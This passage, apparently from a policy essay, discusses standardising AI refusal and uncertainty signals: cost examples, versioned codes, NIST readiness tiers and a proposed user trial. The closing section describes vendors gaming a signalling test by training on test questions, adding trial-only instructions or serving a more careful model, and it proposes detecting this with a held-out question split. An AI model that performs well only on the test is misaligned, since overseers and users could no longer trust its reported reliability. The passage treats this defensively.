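Testing yields almost twice as much. It would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good convention only to 53%.

Now suppose vendors can replace a poor convention with a good one after two years, at no cost. The totals become

adopt now: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−2 + 8 × 3) = 26

test first: 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × (−2 + 7 × 3) = 25.4.

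Adopting at once is now slightly better, because a mistake does little harm and the year of testing delays the benefit. Reversibility can therefore justify adopting at once, but only if replacement is both quick and easy. If it takes *t* years, the totals are 30 − 2*t* for adopting now and 27 − 0.8*t* for testing first, so testing first is better when *t* is more than 2.5. It is also better if a replacement after two years uses up more than 2 units of benefit. The alarm melodies lasted 14 years, and the padlock lasted seven years after the redesign meant to fix it.

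The example leaves out the risk that vendors will keep developing their own signals during the year of testing and may then be unwilling to give them up. If the delay reduced the chance of any agreement to 50%, the value of testing would fall from 19.8 to 9.9, just below the value of adopting a permanent convention at once. Vendors could reduce this risk by agreeing before the test on what they will do if the convention passes.

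### Making a convention easier to replace

Vendors can agree on meanings before wording. A standard might define an abstention, a refusal based on a vendor's rule, and the accuracy that "high confidence" stands for, but let each vendor choose how to express them. A vendor could then change a phrase that misleads people without reopening the agreement. Fixed wording can also become outdated quickly. In early 2024, some vendors' models apologised in nearly every refusal, and a standard that required apologies then would have preserved a habit those vendors had largely dropped by 2026.

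The definitions need testing too. Researchers testing new hospital alarms found considerable disagreement about the eight categories of problem the sounds stood for. Vendors could check their definitions by having several people sort the same few hundred real refusals by reason. If the sorters often disagree, the categories need work before anyone writes phrases for them.

According to *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, auditory icons are the preferred sounds in the revised alarm standard, but manufacturers can comply with other sounds if those perform better on measures that the standard supplies. An AI standard could likewise provide a default phrase for each meaning and accept any other phrase that users understand better in the same test. Users would see less uniform wording, but vendors would have a reason to look for improvements. Small vendors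 might find the test too expensive and use the defaults.

It is sensible to standardise machine-readable codes first, because software can translate an old code into a new one, while people have to relearn a changed display. Developers could display the same code in different ways and compare the results before anyone standardises the display. But codes can also become locked in, as Arthur's model suggests, and existing formats already copy parts of one another.

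Version numbers make codes easier to change. Suppose version 1 has a single code, "rule", for every refusal that a rule requires. Version 2 could divide it into "rule.vendor", "rule.developer" and "rule.law". A program written for version 1 would read only the part before the dot and still work, while a newer program could show the daughter in the crushed-tablets example whether another assistant might answer. This reduces both problems Farrell and Saloner describe, because the first vendors to switch stay compatible with old software and users of that software aren't stranded.

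Words and symbols on the screen are harder to version, because users won't read a version number. It is safer to give a new meaning a new sign. Google replaced the padlock with a different icon rather than trying to teach people another meaning for the old one. The hospitals that changed their wristband colours found that leftovers of an old code can cause confusion if the same sign later means something else.

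An expiry date would make a convention lapse unless new tests supported it. Supporters would then have to show that the convention still works, instead of critics having to prove that it doesn't. The date must come early enough to matter. In the ten-year example, a convention adopted without testing needs replacing within two and a half years, so a first review after five would be too late. A review need not lead to a change, and on-screen signals should change only if the improvement is worth the relearning.

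### Which parts are ready?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published criteria for deciding which AI topics are ready for standards. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) considers the extent to which

- experts and others affected recognise a well-defined need for an international standard;
- participation from around the world would improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption;
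- timely delivery would increase the standard's impact, for example because other standards depend on it;
- the necessary science exists or can be developed.

NIST sorted topics into three tiers by these criteria. It doesn't list signals of refusal or uncertainty as a topic, so the last column of the table is an inference from the topics it does list.

| NIST's tier | Examples | Nearest part of a signalling convention |
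|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology, measurement methods, sharing information about systems with those who deploy them | Definitions, reports of error rates |
| Needs more scientific work or maturity | Test datasets, checks that a product meets a standard | Shared test questions, certification of labels |
| Needs significant foundational work | Helping people interpret AI output, arranging how people and AI work together | Wording and symbols for users |

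On this reading, the parts that users see are the least ready to standardise, which supports agreeing on definitions first. Machine-readable codes don't clearly belong to one tier. The nearest example is recording metadata about where digital content came from, which NIST says may be mature enough to standardise.

NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful, counterproductive or even technically incoherent. The experiments on hedges suggest that this warning applies here, since two phrases with nearly the same meaning had different effects on people's accuracy. But NIST's readiness tiers are qualitative judgements from July 2024, and the April 2025 edition (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial changes. NIST expects that readiness will need to be reassessed, and a good trial could move the wording of signals into a higher tier.

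### A trial of shared signals

A full trial could extend the test outlined earlier, in which each participant uses two assistants of unequal accuracy, to several vendors' real models and three groups of participants. The "native" group would see each vendor's existing signals. The "shared meaning" group would see signals that follow common definitions but keep each vendor's wording. The "shared wording" group would see signals that follow the same definitions and use the same phrases for all vendors. If the two shared groups did equally well, vendors could agree on meanings and leave the wording open.

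The trial should last several weeks so that habituation has time to set in, as it did in Vance and colleagues' study of phone notices. It should also cover several languages, and native speakers should write the signals in each one rather than translate them from English.

Participants need to see right and wrong answers without knowing which are which. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a person who reads 100 will see just five errors, too few to judge how well that person spots them. If half are wrong, participants will learn to distrust the assistants more than they should in real life. The researchers could use realistic error rates during the main weeks and hold a separate final session with more errors.

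The tasks also need consequences, or participants will have no reason to check anything. The researchers could pay them for good decisions, deducting 1 point for each check and 5 for acting on a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of assistants A and B. Medical tasks should be fictional, and participants should get the correct answers at the end so that nobody leaves with dangerous advice.

The main results would be four measures:

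| Measure | What researchers record | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| User calibration | People's estimates that answers are right, compared with the share that are | People give "likely" answers a 95% chance, but 70% are right |
| Discrimination | How often people give a right answer a higher chance than a wrong one | Close to 50%, the result of guessing |
| Reliance | How often people act without checking, separately for right and wrong answers | Shared signals increase reliance on both equally |
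| Dangerous misreadings | What people say a signal means and what they would do next | People think "high confidence" means someone has already checked the answer |

The researchers should ask for estimates on only a sample of answers, because asking every time might make people more careful than usual. They should record checks automatically, because people can overstate how much they check, as participants did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. For refusals, they should mainly measure whether people choose the right next step, such as trying another source when a vendor's rule blocked the answer.

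The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. To compare two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If 85% of people understand the shared signals and 75% understand the native ones, the trial needs about 250 people per group. If the rates are 85% and 80%, it needs about 900 per group. The sample size must count people rather than answers, because 100 judgements by one person are not independent.

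A study with three groups and three languages needs 2,250 people if each combination has 250. If one in five drops out over several weeks, the researchers must recruit about 2,800. That is fewer than the 5,151 people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, but each person would take part for much longer.

Dangerous misreadings are rarer, so researchers can learn less about them from small samples. Suppose the standard allows at most 5% of people to misread a signal dangerously. In a test with 250 people, researchers could be confident that the true rate is below 5% only if about five or fewer made the mistake. Ten mistakes would be 4% of the sample, but the true rate could easily be 6%.

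The researchers should publish their pass marks before they see any results. One reasonable rule would be to adopt the shared signals only if they improve people's decisions overall, stay within the limit on dangerous misreadings, and do not make decisions clearly worse in any language. The existing pass marks for safety symbols could guide the comprehension test. If the signals improved average results but failed in one language, vendors could adopt them elsewhere and redesign them for that language.

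### When vendors tune to the test

Phishing sites got the padlock simply by meeting its technical requirement. A vendor could likewise pass a signalling test without giving its users better signals. It might train its model on the test questions, add special instructions for the trial, or supply a more careful version than the one it sells. The Navy's keyboard study also illustrates why people with a stake in the result shouldn't run the test.

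Tuning a model to a test helps users if the test resembles real use and the model learns to signal doubt more clearly. It is a problem when the model improves only on the test. To detect this, an independent tester could write one large set of questions, divide it at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. Suppose a vendor's "high confidence" answers are right 95% of the time on the public half and 84% on the secret half, with 200 such answers in each. The margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, so an 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the questions were divided at random, the secret half is unlikely to be that much harder, so the most likely explanation is that the model was tuned to the public half.

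Test questions don't stay secret for long once a tester sends them to a vendor's servers, so the tester should retire them after use and write new ones. The tester should also use ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times, which makes it harder for a vendor to supply a special version for the test. Recording the model's version each time can help reveal whether an update has changed the signals since the last test.
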